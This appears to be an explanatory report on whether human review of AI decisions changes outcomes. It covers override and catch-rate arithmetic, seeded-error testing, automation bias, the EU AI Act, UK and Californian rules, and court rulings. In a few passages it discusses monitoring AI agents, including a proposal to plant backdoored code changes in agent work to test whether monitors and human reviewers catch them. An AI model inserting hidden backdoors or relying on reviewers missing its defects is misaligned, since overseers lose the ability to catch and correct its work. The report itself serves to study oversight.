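# Compliance and governance in AI oversight: do documented human review steps change decisions?

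## What a review step is and how to tell whether it changes decisions

Organisations that use AI to sort job applications, assess benefit claims or read medical scans often require a person to look at the system's recommendation before it takes effect, and some laws require this too. The person accepts or changes the recommendation, and the software records that somebody looked. Regulators and companies call this human oversight, human review or keeping "a human in the loop". The record alone is seldom enough to tell whether the review changes decisions.

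Take a recruiter whose screening tool scores every applicant red, amber or green. The recruiter can open each applicant's answers, and training has taught the recruiter to review all the scores. In practice the recruiter reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones, glances at the red ones and clicks "reject". The system logs a human review each time. Apart from the log entry, this is an example in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator. The ICO asks whether a person had real influence over the decision, with the authority and competence to alter it. It concludes that the recruiter "rubber-stamped" the red rejections, so that in law the software alone made them. The green candidates, on the same afternoon and from the same recruiter, may well have had a proper review. The log entries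 for the two groups look alike. (The example illustrates what the regulator heard from over 30 employers who volunteered to talk to it for the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which was not an audit.)

### Compliance and governance

A *review step* is a point where a named person must look at an AI output, or a planned use of AI, before it takes effect, and must record having done so. *Compliance* here means being able to show that the step took place. *Governance* is the arrangement of authority, information, time and incentives that determines whether the reviewer can change the outcome. The recruiter's employer has compliance for every applicant but only part of the governance. The recruiter has the authority to advance a red candidate and can read the candidate's answers, but has a long queue and probably little incentive to finish it.

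Other writers use "compliance" and "governance" more loosely. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' data protection authority, warns against "blind compliance with automated outputs". Compliance there means obeying the machine. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), "compliance oversight" is an active job, such as that of a hospital officer who uses patient reports to order the retraining of a model. That officer has real power over the outcome and so belongs under governance in the sense above. Conversely, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes American states building AI "governance" out of inventories, impact assessments and review obligations, any of which an agency could complete without giving a reviewer more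 time or authority. Spatola worries that policymakers will mistake human presence for human judgment, which is close to the distinction between compliance and governance.

Good governance also needs records. Even if a reviewer has authority, time and the ability to spot errors, nobody can work out afterwards how often the reviewer and the AI differed, or which of them was right, unless someone recorded both the AI's recommendation and the reviewer's decision. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists what an organisation should check before it believes its own declaration of oversight: how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, their reasons, the time they spend, their training and how they handle exceptions. Checking any of these requires a record of more than the reviewer's click.

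Reviewing a single decision is different from reviewing a whole system before launch. The EDPS regards review during operation as more consequential, because the operator can still step in before a particular output takes effect. The ICO likewise says that managers and psychologists who help design a scoring model have not reviewed any individual's application, because they did their work long before that person applied. Yet some faults are hard to see one case at a time. A recruiter who reads one rejected application cannot tell that the tool marks down a whole group of people, so Gaube and colleagues assign group fairness to "systemic" oversight, which uses data from many decisions over days or weeks.

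The two kinds of review also call for different evidence. Someone who reviews thousands of recommendations leaves enough data to calculate rates. A committee that considers a handful of launches a year does not, and an observer has to ask instead whether it ever delayed, altered or stopped one, and whether it could have.

### Conduct, decisions and results

A review step might change what the reviewer does, such as opening the file and reading it. It might also change the decision, or what happens to the people the decision affects. Evidence of one of these effects is not evidence of the others. An obstetrics trial that didn't involve AI shows how much these effects can differ.

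In *Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections*, Althabe, Belizan and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned matched hospitals in Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Guatemala and Mexico to adopt a new rule or continue as before. The rule required a doctor who had decided on a non-emergency caesarean to consult a second doctor of equal or higher rank, who applied written guidelines and discussed the case. The first doctor still made the final decision. The analysis covered 149,276 women at 34 hospitals and compared the six months before the rule with the six months after it.

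Doctors' conduct changed a great deal. *Hospitals with Second Opinion Policy Perform Fewer Cesarean Sections*, London's digest of the trial, reports that they obtained the second opinion for 88% of non-emergency caesareans. Decisions appeared to change little, since the second doctor agreed 96% of the time and the first doctor dropped the plan to operate in only 2% of cases. Yet the caesarean rate fell by 7% relative to the comparison hospitals, even though someone auditing the consultation forms would probably have called the review a formality. The researchers found no difference in deaths of mothers or babies, or in admissions to intensive care.

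If a rate falls by 7% when reviewers reverse 2% of decisions, one explanation is that doctors anticipate the review. A doctor who knows that a colleague will ask for reasons may never propose a doubtful operation, and the log doesn't record operations that nobody proposes.

The trial does not establish this, though. Doctors in the hospitals with the rule also received flowcharts for the main reasons to operate. Osis et al. (2006) surveyed the Brazilian participants in *Brazilian doctors' perspective on the second opinion strategy before a C-section*. Among doctors at hospitals with the rule who thought it effective, 54% gave most credit to the written protocol and 29% to the consultant. Chance could also account for some of the measured effect. *Maternity service organisational interventions that aim to reduce caesarean section*, a systematic review, puts the fall at 1.9 percentage points,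 with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 3.8. A fall of 0.1 points from the starting rate of 26% is a relative fall of less than half a per cent, which the logged reversals alone could explain.

American health insurance provides stronger evidence that a review requirement can change people's decisions before any reviewer acts. Under prior authorisation, an insurer pays for certain drugs only after a doctor has filled in a form and the insurer has approved it. In *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024) studied low-income patients in Medicare's drug programme whom the government had randomly assigned to insurance plans. Some plans required authorisation for a given drug and others did not, so the comparison is close to an experiment. The requirement cut use of the restricted drugs by 26.9%. Some doctors may not apply because they expect a refusal or because the paperwork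 takes effort, and some patients may learn of the requirement at the pharmacy counter and never go back to the doctor. In the simple model at the start of the study, doctors predict refusals perfectly, so an insurer's log would show no refusals even though the requirement was still deterring prescriptions.

Here too, changed decisions did not necessarily mean better results. About half of the deterred use shifted to another drug in the same class, and the other half was not replaced by any drug in that class. Brot and colleagues' estimates of the effect on health were too imprecise to rule out either serious harm or real benefit.

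Anticipation of review probably matters less for single AI recommendations, because a fixed scoring tool produces the same scores whether or not a recruiter will look at them. Anticipation can only have an effect through people, such as the manager who sets the tool's cut-off or the product team that drops a feature because it expects awkward questions from a launch committee.

### The arithmetic of overrides

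Many organisations can at least count how often reviewers disagree with the machine. The *override rate* is the share of all AI recommendations that reviewers change. It is easy to collect and easy to misread, because it lumps together two opposite events. The reviewer may have corrected a wrong recommendation, and the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct is the *catch rate*. Or the reviewer may have replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong decision, which is a *false override*. The number of errors left at the end is

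Final errors = AI errors − errors caught + false overrides.

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 500 of them wrong. Reviewer A overrides 200 recommendations, 150 of which were wrong. Reviewer B overrides 600, 200 of which were wrong.

| | No review | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 0 | 200 | 600 |
| Override rate | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| AI errors caught | 0 | 150 | 200 |
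| Catch rate | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| False overrides | 0 | 50 | 400 |
| Final errors | 500 | 400 | 700 |

B leaves 200 more errors than the machine would have made alone, despite looking like the more vigilant reviewer, with three times A's override rate and a higher catch rate. For yes-or-no decisions, review reduces errors only when more than half of the overrides are right. Three-quarters of A's overrides are right, compared with a third of B's.

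This treats all errors as equally bad, which they may not be. B catches 50 AI errors that A misses but makes 350 more false overrides, so B would be better if missing an AI error did more than seven times the damage of a false override. That is conceivable in cancer screening but harder to believe in recruitment.

The formula also implies that a reviewer can go from useful to slightly harmful when the system improves. Suppose the developer reduces the system's errors to 100 in 10,000 recommendations, while reviewer A still catches 30% of errors and wrongly changes about one in 190 correct recommendations. A now catches 30 errors and adds about 52, leaving a total of about 122, compared with 100 without review. A review step that was useful therefore needs measuring again after a major update.

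Overrides sometimes make decisions worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examines 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers saw each applicant's result as green, yellow or red and could still hire whom they liked. Adopting the test lengthened the average stay of new hires by about 15%, according to *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. But among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who more often hired against the test's advice had hires who left sooner on average. Length of stay is a narrow measure of a good hire, and some individual managers may have overridden the test wisely. Still, a firm that rewarded frequent overrides as proof of careful review would have favoured managers whose hires tended to leave sooner.

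A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. If the system was wrong in the other 5% of cases, the agreement rate would be 95% whether the officers corrected exactly those cases or changed 5% of recommendations at random. Random changes would have made the decisions less accurate overall.

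*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It holds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. That is right when there are enough cases, but too harsh when there are few. If a system errs 1% of the time, a batch of 50 recommendations has about a 60% chance of containing no errors.

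A machine's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how accurate it will be when combined with a human reviewer. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures the two together. The study had 16 AI agents answer audit questions about patient records, then calculated what share of each agent's answers a person would have to review for the combined accuracy to reach 76%. One agent was 72.8% accurate on its own and would need human review of 39.2% of cases. Another was slightly less accurate, at 72.5%, but would need review of only 29.6%. These percentages depend on the framework's assumptions about how well the human reviewer performs.

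### Measuring the catch rate

To calculate a catch rate, you have to know which recommendations were wrong, and in ordinary work nobody does. One way around this is for the organisation to add *seeded cases*, which contain known errors, to the reviewer's queue.

Airport security offers a precedent in Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes. The system inserts pictures of fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray screening at unpredictable intervals, and screeners learn immediately whether they found or missed each one. The equivalent for the recruiter would be an invented applicant who is well qualified but has a red score.

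If an organisation seeds 60 cases and its reviewers catch 18, the catch rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 20% to 43%. This shows that the reviewers miss more than half of such errors, but 60 cases are too few to tell reviewer A from reviewer B in the example above. A reviewer who caught 24 of 60 would have an interval from about 29% to 53%, which overlaps widely with the first. With 600 seeded cases and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 26% to 34%.

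A catch rate measured with seeded errors applies only to similar errors, and invented errors may be more obvious or stranger than real ones. Reviewers may pay more attention when they know tests are coming; the EDPS recommends Threat Image Projection mainly to keep screeners alert. The measured rate may therefore overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch without such tests. Seeded errors also do not measure false overrides, so the organisation needs to seed cases with known correct recommendations as well, or have someone independent recheck a sample of overrides.

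Despite these limits, seeding is a better test than asking the reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote code. They ran generic checks and did not look for evidence that could have exposed the fault, so they felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure.

AI companies could apply the same test to their own staff. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the work of a company's AI agents and counting the share that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers miss. This measures the whole chain, including flaws that never reach a person because the monitor did not flag them. As of November 2026, no one had published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

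Where seeding defects is too risky or laborious, an organisation can track real ones instead. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record, for a sample of AI-generated work, whether a person reviewed it, how severe each defect was, and whether the defect was found during review, afterwards or only once the work was in use. This method overstates the catch rate because it leaves out defects that nobody finds. If review finds 30 defects and users later find 20, the catch rate appears to be 60%, but if another 50 remain undiscovered, the true rate is 30%.

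### Automation bias and the need for a comparison

The usual explanation for low catch rates is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the standard definition from earlier work on automation, which separates two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation. In an omission error, a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag. A related idea is *automation complacency*. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Neither term implies laziness, since trusting a tool that is nearly always right is sensible most of the time. That is also why the habit is hard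 to break for the one case in twenty where it does harm.

A reviewer might miss an error because it is hard to spot rather than because the software misled them, so a missed error alone does not show automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* separates these causes by including a condition in which participants prescribed without software support. Compared with that condition, correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than with no software.

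Claims about review steps need a comparison for the same reason. A log may show that reviewers changed 200 recommendations, and a recheck may show that 150 of the changes were right, but a claim that the review step caused an improvement is also a claim about what would have happened otherwise. The comparison may be with the AI acting alone, a person deciding without AI, or the same people reviewing in another way, such as writing down their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. Written judgements also show how often reviewers abandon their own view after seeing the recommendation. An organisation can randomly assign cases, reviewers or offices to different arrangements, as the caesarean trial did with hospitals. Comparing last year with this year gives weaker evidence, because the AI system, the staff and the mix of cases may all have changed.

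Comparing final errors with the AI's own errors on the same cases, as the table above does, also has a flaw, because it assumes that the AI would have made 500 errors whether or not anyone reviewed its work. The EDPS warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly when they expect people to catch its mistakes. Suppose a company counts on reviewer A and launches a version that makes 700 errors instead of 500. A catches 210 of them and adds about 49 false overrides, which leaves 539. In the log, A would appear to have removed a net 161 errors, but the people affected would have been better off with the more careful launch and no reviewer, which would have left 500 errors.

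## What laws and guidance require of the human reviewer

A law can require a person to review an AI decision before it takes effect. A stricter law requires the reviewer to have the authority, skill and information to change the outcome. Over the past decade, lawmakers and regulators have moved from the first requirement towards the second. A law could also require a measured result, for instance that reviewers correct at least half of a system's errors, but none of the laws and guidance described here does so.

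### The picture in 2022

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals and sorted them by the principle each one stressed. Ten concern risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare, which Green included because the tools were controversial. The counts therefore describe Green's collection, not all the world's laws.

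Twenty of the documents, all bills or enacted laws, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Taken literally, the article lets an organisation escape the restriction by putting a person into the process, and it doesn't specify what that person has to do. Twelve of the twenty also let people ask for a human to review an automated decision afterwards.

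Another 14 documents stress human discretion. Canada's directive for federal agencies, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when the stakes are high. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing because they kept discretion over how to use them. Discretion alone is not enough for effective review, because a judge who is free to depart from a risk score may have no way of telling when it is wrong.

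The remaining seven, including a Washington State law on facial recognition, call for "meaningful" human input. Green found that under these documents, a reviewer should broadly be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh other relevant information. But none of them contained a standard for deciding whether a particular review was meaningful. Most of the rules that have appeared since are attempts to set one.

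### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, splits responsibility for the reviewer between the *provider*, which develops a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. *Article 14*, from the European Commission's online text of the Act as consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of "automation bias".

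Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, human oversight "shall aim to prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This comes closer to requiring a result than anything in the GDPR, but it is still an aim, and the detailed duties that follow all concern what reviewers must be able to do. The recruiter in the ICO's example could already open an applicant's answers and advance a candidate rated red, but still rubber-stamped the red rejections.

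The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". "Support" might include a manageable queue, but the article doesn't mention workload, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs may record only what the system did, not what the reviewer decided.

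The Act prescribes the review step in detail for one use, identifying people remotely, such as by matching faces in a crowd against a list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Separate checks are important because a second reviewer who has seen a colleague's verdict may just go along with it. However, EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and these are some of the areas where a false match does the most harm.

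None of this binds the recruiter's employer yet. The duties for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include tools for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, were due to apply from August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, systems already on the market by then will fall under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them later, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. An employer that buys its screening tool in 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to ensure that its recruiters have the competence, authority and support that Article 26 describes. For now, the main EU rule on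 human review is the GDPR's Article 22, which is older and vaguer.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, rewrote Britain's version of Article 22. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The word "meaningful" had previously appeared mainly in guidance, and Parliament did not define it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and a minister can declare by regulation that particular arrangements do or don't count as meaningful.

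The same section sets a much lower bar for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated even if the officer with that opportunity never used it. It is unusual for one piece of legislation to contain separate tests for the review step and the reviewer's capability, and the drafters evidently understood the difference between the two.

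For everyone else, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives five criteria for human review of automated decision-making (ADM). The reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and should be able to influence that outcome. The reviewer also needs "discretion and authority to alter the decision" and enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. The reviewer should take into account the data and factors on which the decision rests. The ICO expects this for every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are insufficient because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Organisations should also record how the human took part.

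One of the ICO's examples shows how much room for judgement remains. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, but doesn't say whether the manager asked the employee for an explanation or had ever reviewed such a flag and decided against a warning. An employer whose manager approves every flag could describe its process in nearly the same words.

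These criteria are still a draft, which the ICO published for consultation on 31 March 2026. The ICO's landing page for the guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), says the previous version will be withdrawn once the new one is final. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO expected to finish in the summer, but on 13 November the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

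### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement in rules that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and health care. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the technology's output, review the output together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

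The part about other information is the most demanding. A recruiter who understands a red score and has the power to ignore it, but clicks "reject" without opening the application, has not met the definition. California thus requires reviewers to consider other information as well as be able to interpret and overrule the score, but it doesn't require them to do this well. A recruiter who opens every application, reads it with the score in mind and always agrees with the score would probably pass.

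Colorado's statute on automated decisions, SB 26-189, applies from the same day.

### Why a nominal reviewer is valuable

*Humans in the lead* (2026), from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), explains that human review has two functions in British data protection law. Organisations may have to carry it out, and it also determines whether the special rules on solely automated decisions apply to them. The definitions in the GDPR and in California's rules have the same effect, so an organisation that can show that it has a qualifying reviewer is exempt from a set of obligations.

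This gives organisations an incentive to use the cheapest reviewer who meets the requirements. Green warned that laws restricting "solely" automated decisions might encourage them to add superficial oversight, since any nominal human involvement satisfies the letter of the law.

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications. A recruiter who spends 20 seconds on each one needs about 56 hours, and one who spends ten minutes needs about 1,667. If both leave identical log entries and nobody checks anything beyond the log, the employer gets the same legal benefit from either review, though the faster one takes a thirtieth of the time.

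How much an organisation gains from having a human reviewer depends on what the law would otherwise require. Under the GDPR, it would need the person's explicit consent, a contract that made the automated decision necessary, or a law that authorised it, and it would have to explain the decision. Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* recounts a 2025 ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which the EU Court of Justice confirmed that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of the logic behind an automated decision and of its result. Explaining a complicated scoring model to every rejected applicant is expensive, and an employer with a recruiter in the process can argue that it doesn't have to.

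The 2025 Act gives British organisations less reason to appoint a nominal human reviewer. The ICO, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions" to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Most organisations can now let software decide alone, provided that they tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. An employer may find this cheaper than paying recruiters to approve decisions as a formality. A modified form of the old prohibition still applies to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records or ethnicity, so organisations have the most to gain from a nominal reviewer in those cases.

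The drawback of the British approach is that it relies more on review after the decision. Green objects that a right to human intervention puts the burden on people already harmed by a bad decision, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to exercise that right. The duty to inform people partly addresses the lack of knowledge, but it doesn't help an applicant who would rather apply elsewhere than challenge a rejection.

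Covering every case also makes it harder to learn from them. In the 56 hours it takes to glance at 10,000 applications, the recruiter could read about 333 randomly chosen ones properly, which would probably reveal more about the tool's faults. Under the ICO's draft, however, the other 9,667 decisions would be solely automated. The ICO's position makes sense if the purpose is to protect each applicant, since a sample doesn't protect applicants outside it. An employer that wanted to know whether its review worked would need the careful sample as well.

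### How courts treated the nominal reviewer

European judges have shown that they will examine the human review itself, not only the record of it. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that members of its risk team had examined the cases, which a lower court had accepted in 2021. The appeal court rejected this argument because Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had, and it described the human intervention as not much more than a symbolic act. In a companion case, the court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to tell its drivers more about how it used their data in automated decisions.

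In the Uber case, the judges required the company to show that its reviewers were capable. Uber could say that people had been involved, but it also needed evidence of what those people knew and could do. An employer that kept only a record of clicks would have the same problem. But good evidence of qualifications might have satisfied the court even if the reviewers had missed most of the system's errors, because nobody had measured how many they missed.

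In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan. An applicant whom a lender had refused wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The judges reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could be left without an explanation, because the lender usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

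After SCHUFA, adding a bank employee at the end of the process doesn't necessarily take the case out of Article 22. The evidence also differed from that in Amsterdam. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal, so the EU judges could rely on the pattern of decisions without examining any employee's training.

That pattern is weak evidence about the quality of review. As with the Spanish police officers and their risk tool, frequent agreement may mean rubber-stamping or a score that is nearly always right. This didn't matter to the court, which was asking how heavily the lender relied on the score, not whether doing so was wise. The judges gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The ruling came after Britain left the EU, so it does not bind British courts.

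Regulators can impose serious penalties when there is no real reviewer. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The Dutch data protection authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or poor customer reviews, and permanently deactivated some whose reviews stayed low. Uber has appealed, and there is no final judgment.

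Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says people now take part in such decisions (Biçer, 2026, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*). If so, the fine has led Uber to add a review step. But better decisions about drivers would depend on how much those people know, how long they have for each case and how often they correct the software, and Uber's statement doesn't cover any of these.

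### Effective challenge in banking

Concern about bank losses led American bank supervisors to describe a more exacting kind of review well before the current AI laws. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 11-7. It covered the statistical models that banks use to price loans or estimate losses, and it introduced the term *effective challenge* for critical analysis by objective, informed people who can bring about changes. Under the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. The supervisors suggested that banks strengthen the incentives by separating the challengers from the model's developers and designing pay to encourage challenge.

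The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the supervisors issued jointly, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. It keeps effective challenge, which should come from people with suitable expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and the organisational standing and influence "to effect any change". The definition no longer includes incentives, although the supervisors still say that clear roles can help to manage conflicts of interest between developers and validators.

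This is the strongest description of a reviewer's capability in any of these texts. Unlike the reviewers in the others, a bank's challengers study the model itself, usually before the bank first uses it and again as conditions change. They compare its outputs with what later happened to the borrowers. If they find a fault and have the influence to get it fixed, they correct thousands of decisions at once, including errors that a loan officer reading one file could never have noticed. Comparing outputs with outcomes is also a test of results, which the laws on individual decisions lack, but it tests the model rather than the challengers. The guidance does not suggest that a bank plant a known fault in a model to see whether the challengers find it.

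The revised guidance also has less legal force than many bankers believed the old guidance had. According to Davis Polk's *Visual memo key changes under federal banking agencies revised model risk*, a law firm's briefing, examiners long treated the 2011 guidance as though it had the force of law. Under the 2026 version, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they may still act against unsafe or unsound practices. The new version is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. A bank that lets an AI agent recommend which customers get loans must therefore decide for itself what counts as effective challenge of that agent.

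The texts overlap a good deal on authority and competence and much less on the other conditions that shape a review.

| What the reviewer needs | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | ICO draft criteria | California rules | US bank guidance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to override or reverse the output | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Authority to make or change the decision | Standing and influence to bring about changes |
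| Competence | Necessary competence and training | Suitable training and qualifications | Knowledge of how to interpret and use the output | Appropriate expertise |
| Information | The system's limits and how to interpret its output | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information | Not part of the definition |
| Time for each case | Nothing beyond "necessary support" | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
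| Independence or incentives | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Sufficient independence to stay objective |

The recruiter with the red applications lacked time, and probably any reason to spend it on people the software had already marked down. An employer could fully meet the requirements in the first three rows without changing how the recruiter reviewed those applications. Lawmakers may have had good reasons for not setting a minimum time per case, since a fair minimum for a parking fine would be far too short for a cancer scan. They could still have required organisations to set and justify their own minimum.

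### How anyone would prove compliance

Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, inspectors will need a way to tell whether reviewers can oversee a system "effectively". In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer and colleagues (2025) argue that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess such a requirement. They compare checklists with empirical tests and find serious problems with both.

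An inspector with a checklist might confirm that the screen has an override button, that the reviewers attended a course on automation bias and that a manager has given them written authority to depart from the software. This is cheap, and the inspector can treat every company alike. But the checklist covers only the conditions for good review. A reviewer may attend the course, agree with all of it and still accept wrong recommendations at the same rate as before.

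An empirical test would measure what reviewers do when they use the system. This evidence is much more relevant, but collecting it takes far more resources, and the result holds only for the setting tested. A test on experienced radiologists in a quiet room reveals little about how a tired junior doctor would perform on a night shift. It is also unclear how soon a company should repeat the test after it updates the system or replaces its staff.

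It is easy to underestimate how many cases are needed to test reviewer training. Suppose a company wants to know whether its course on automation bias raises the catch rate from 30% to 40%. It randomly assigns half of its reviewers to take the course and adds seeded cases to everyone's queue. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, it needs about 356 seeded cases in each group, and more if a few reviewers handle most of them. If one in twenty cases in the queue is seeded, each group must review over 7,000 cases. A national benefits agency could manage this in a week or two, but a company that hires 30 people a year could not run the test and would have to rely on evidence from the provider or from other users of the same tool.

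The Act doesn't set a pass mark for tests of human reviewers. Catching 40% of errors might be excellent where errors are subtle and poor where they are obvious. A regulator could start by asking whether reviewers leave fewer errors than the system makes alone, a modest standard that some review steps would still fail. The standard would need adjusting where missing an error does far more damage than overriding a correct output.

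Compliance is hardest to prove for automation bias, because the AI Act requires awareness of a mental habit. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal meaning of this duty and concludes that it will be hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether the provider put a warning in the manual, but it is much harder to establish whether a reviewer was aware of the bias when making a decision, and harder still to show that greater awareness would have changed the decision.

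*Automation bias in the AI Act* also objects that Article 14 places this duty on the provider, when many causes of automation bias lie in the design of the work and its setting. The provider can warn the recruiter about over-reliance, but the employer sets the length of the queue and decides whether anyone gets credit for overturning a red rating. Article 26, which governs the employer, doesn't mention automation bias. The paper therefore raises the possibility of regulating the risk of bias directly instead of requiring awareness of it. More immediately, it proposes that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI. There is still time for that, because the high-risk duties have been postponed, partly because of difficulties with the standards, as Orrick reports.

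Green, who thinks that oversight mandates lend legitimacy to faulty systems, would require evidence before a government agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to publish evidence that people can oversee the algorithm in the way it proposes and that the algorithm improves their decisions, and the public would have to approve. That evidence would often have to come from a trial or from another agency, though, and reviewers may behave differently once the trial is over and their caseload has grown. The agency would therefore need to keep collecting evidence after the approval.

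## Why organisations adopt review steps that change little

Some laws give organisations a reason to appoint the cheapest reviewer who qualifies, but organisations also add review steps that no law requires. Sociologists studied this behaviour long before organisations used AI, and their theories explain how a step can last for years without changing decisions, often without anyone meaning to deceive.

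### Looking responsible

The best-known theory comes from Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*. In outline, their argument is:

1. Funders, courts and customers often cannot judge an organisation's work directly, so they look for the departments, policies and procedures that they expect a responsible organisation to have.
2. An organisation that has these gains trust and money, and one that lacks them risks a charge of negligence, whether or not they improve the work.
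3. The procedures are general, while the work varies from case to case. Strict enforcement would disrupt the work, and close inspection would expose how badly the two fit.
4. Organisations therefore keep the procedures, let staff work much as before and avoid inspecting either too closely.

Meyer and Rowan call the resulting gap *decoupling*. One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which protects an organisation from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Another is the economic analysis attached to a company's plan. Perhaps nobody reads or believes it, but if the plan fails, the managers can show that they acted prudently. A log of human reviews helps an employer in the same way when a rejected applicant complains.

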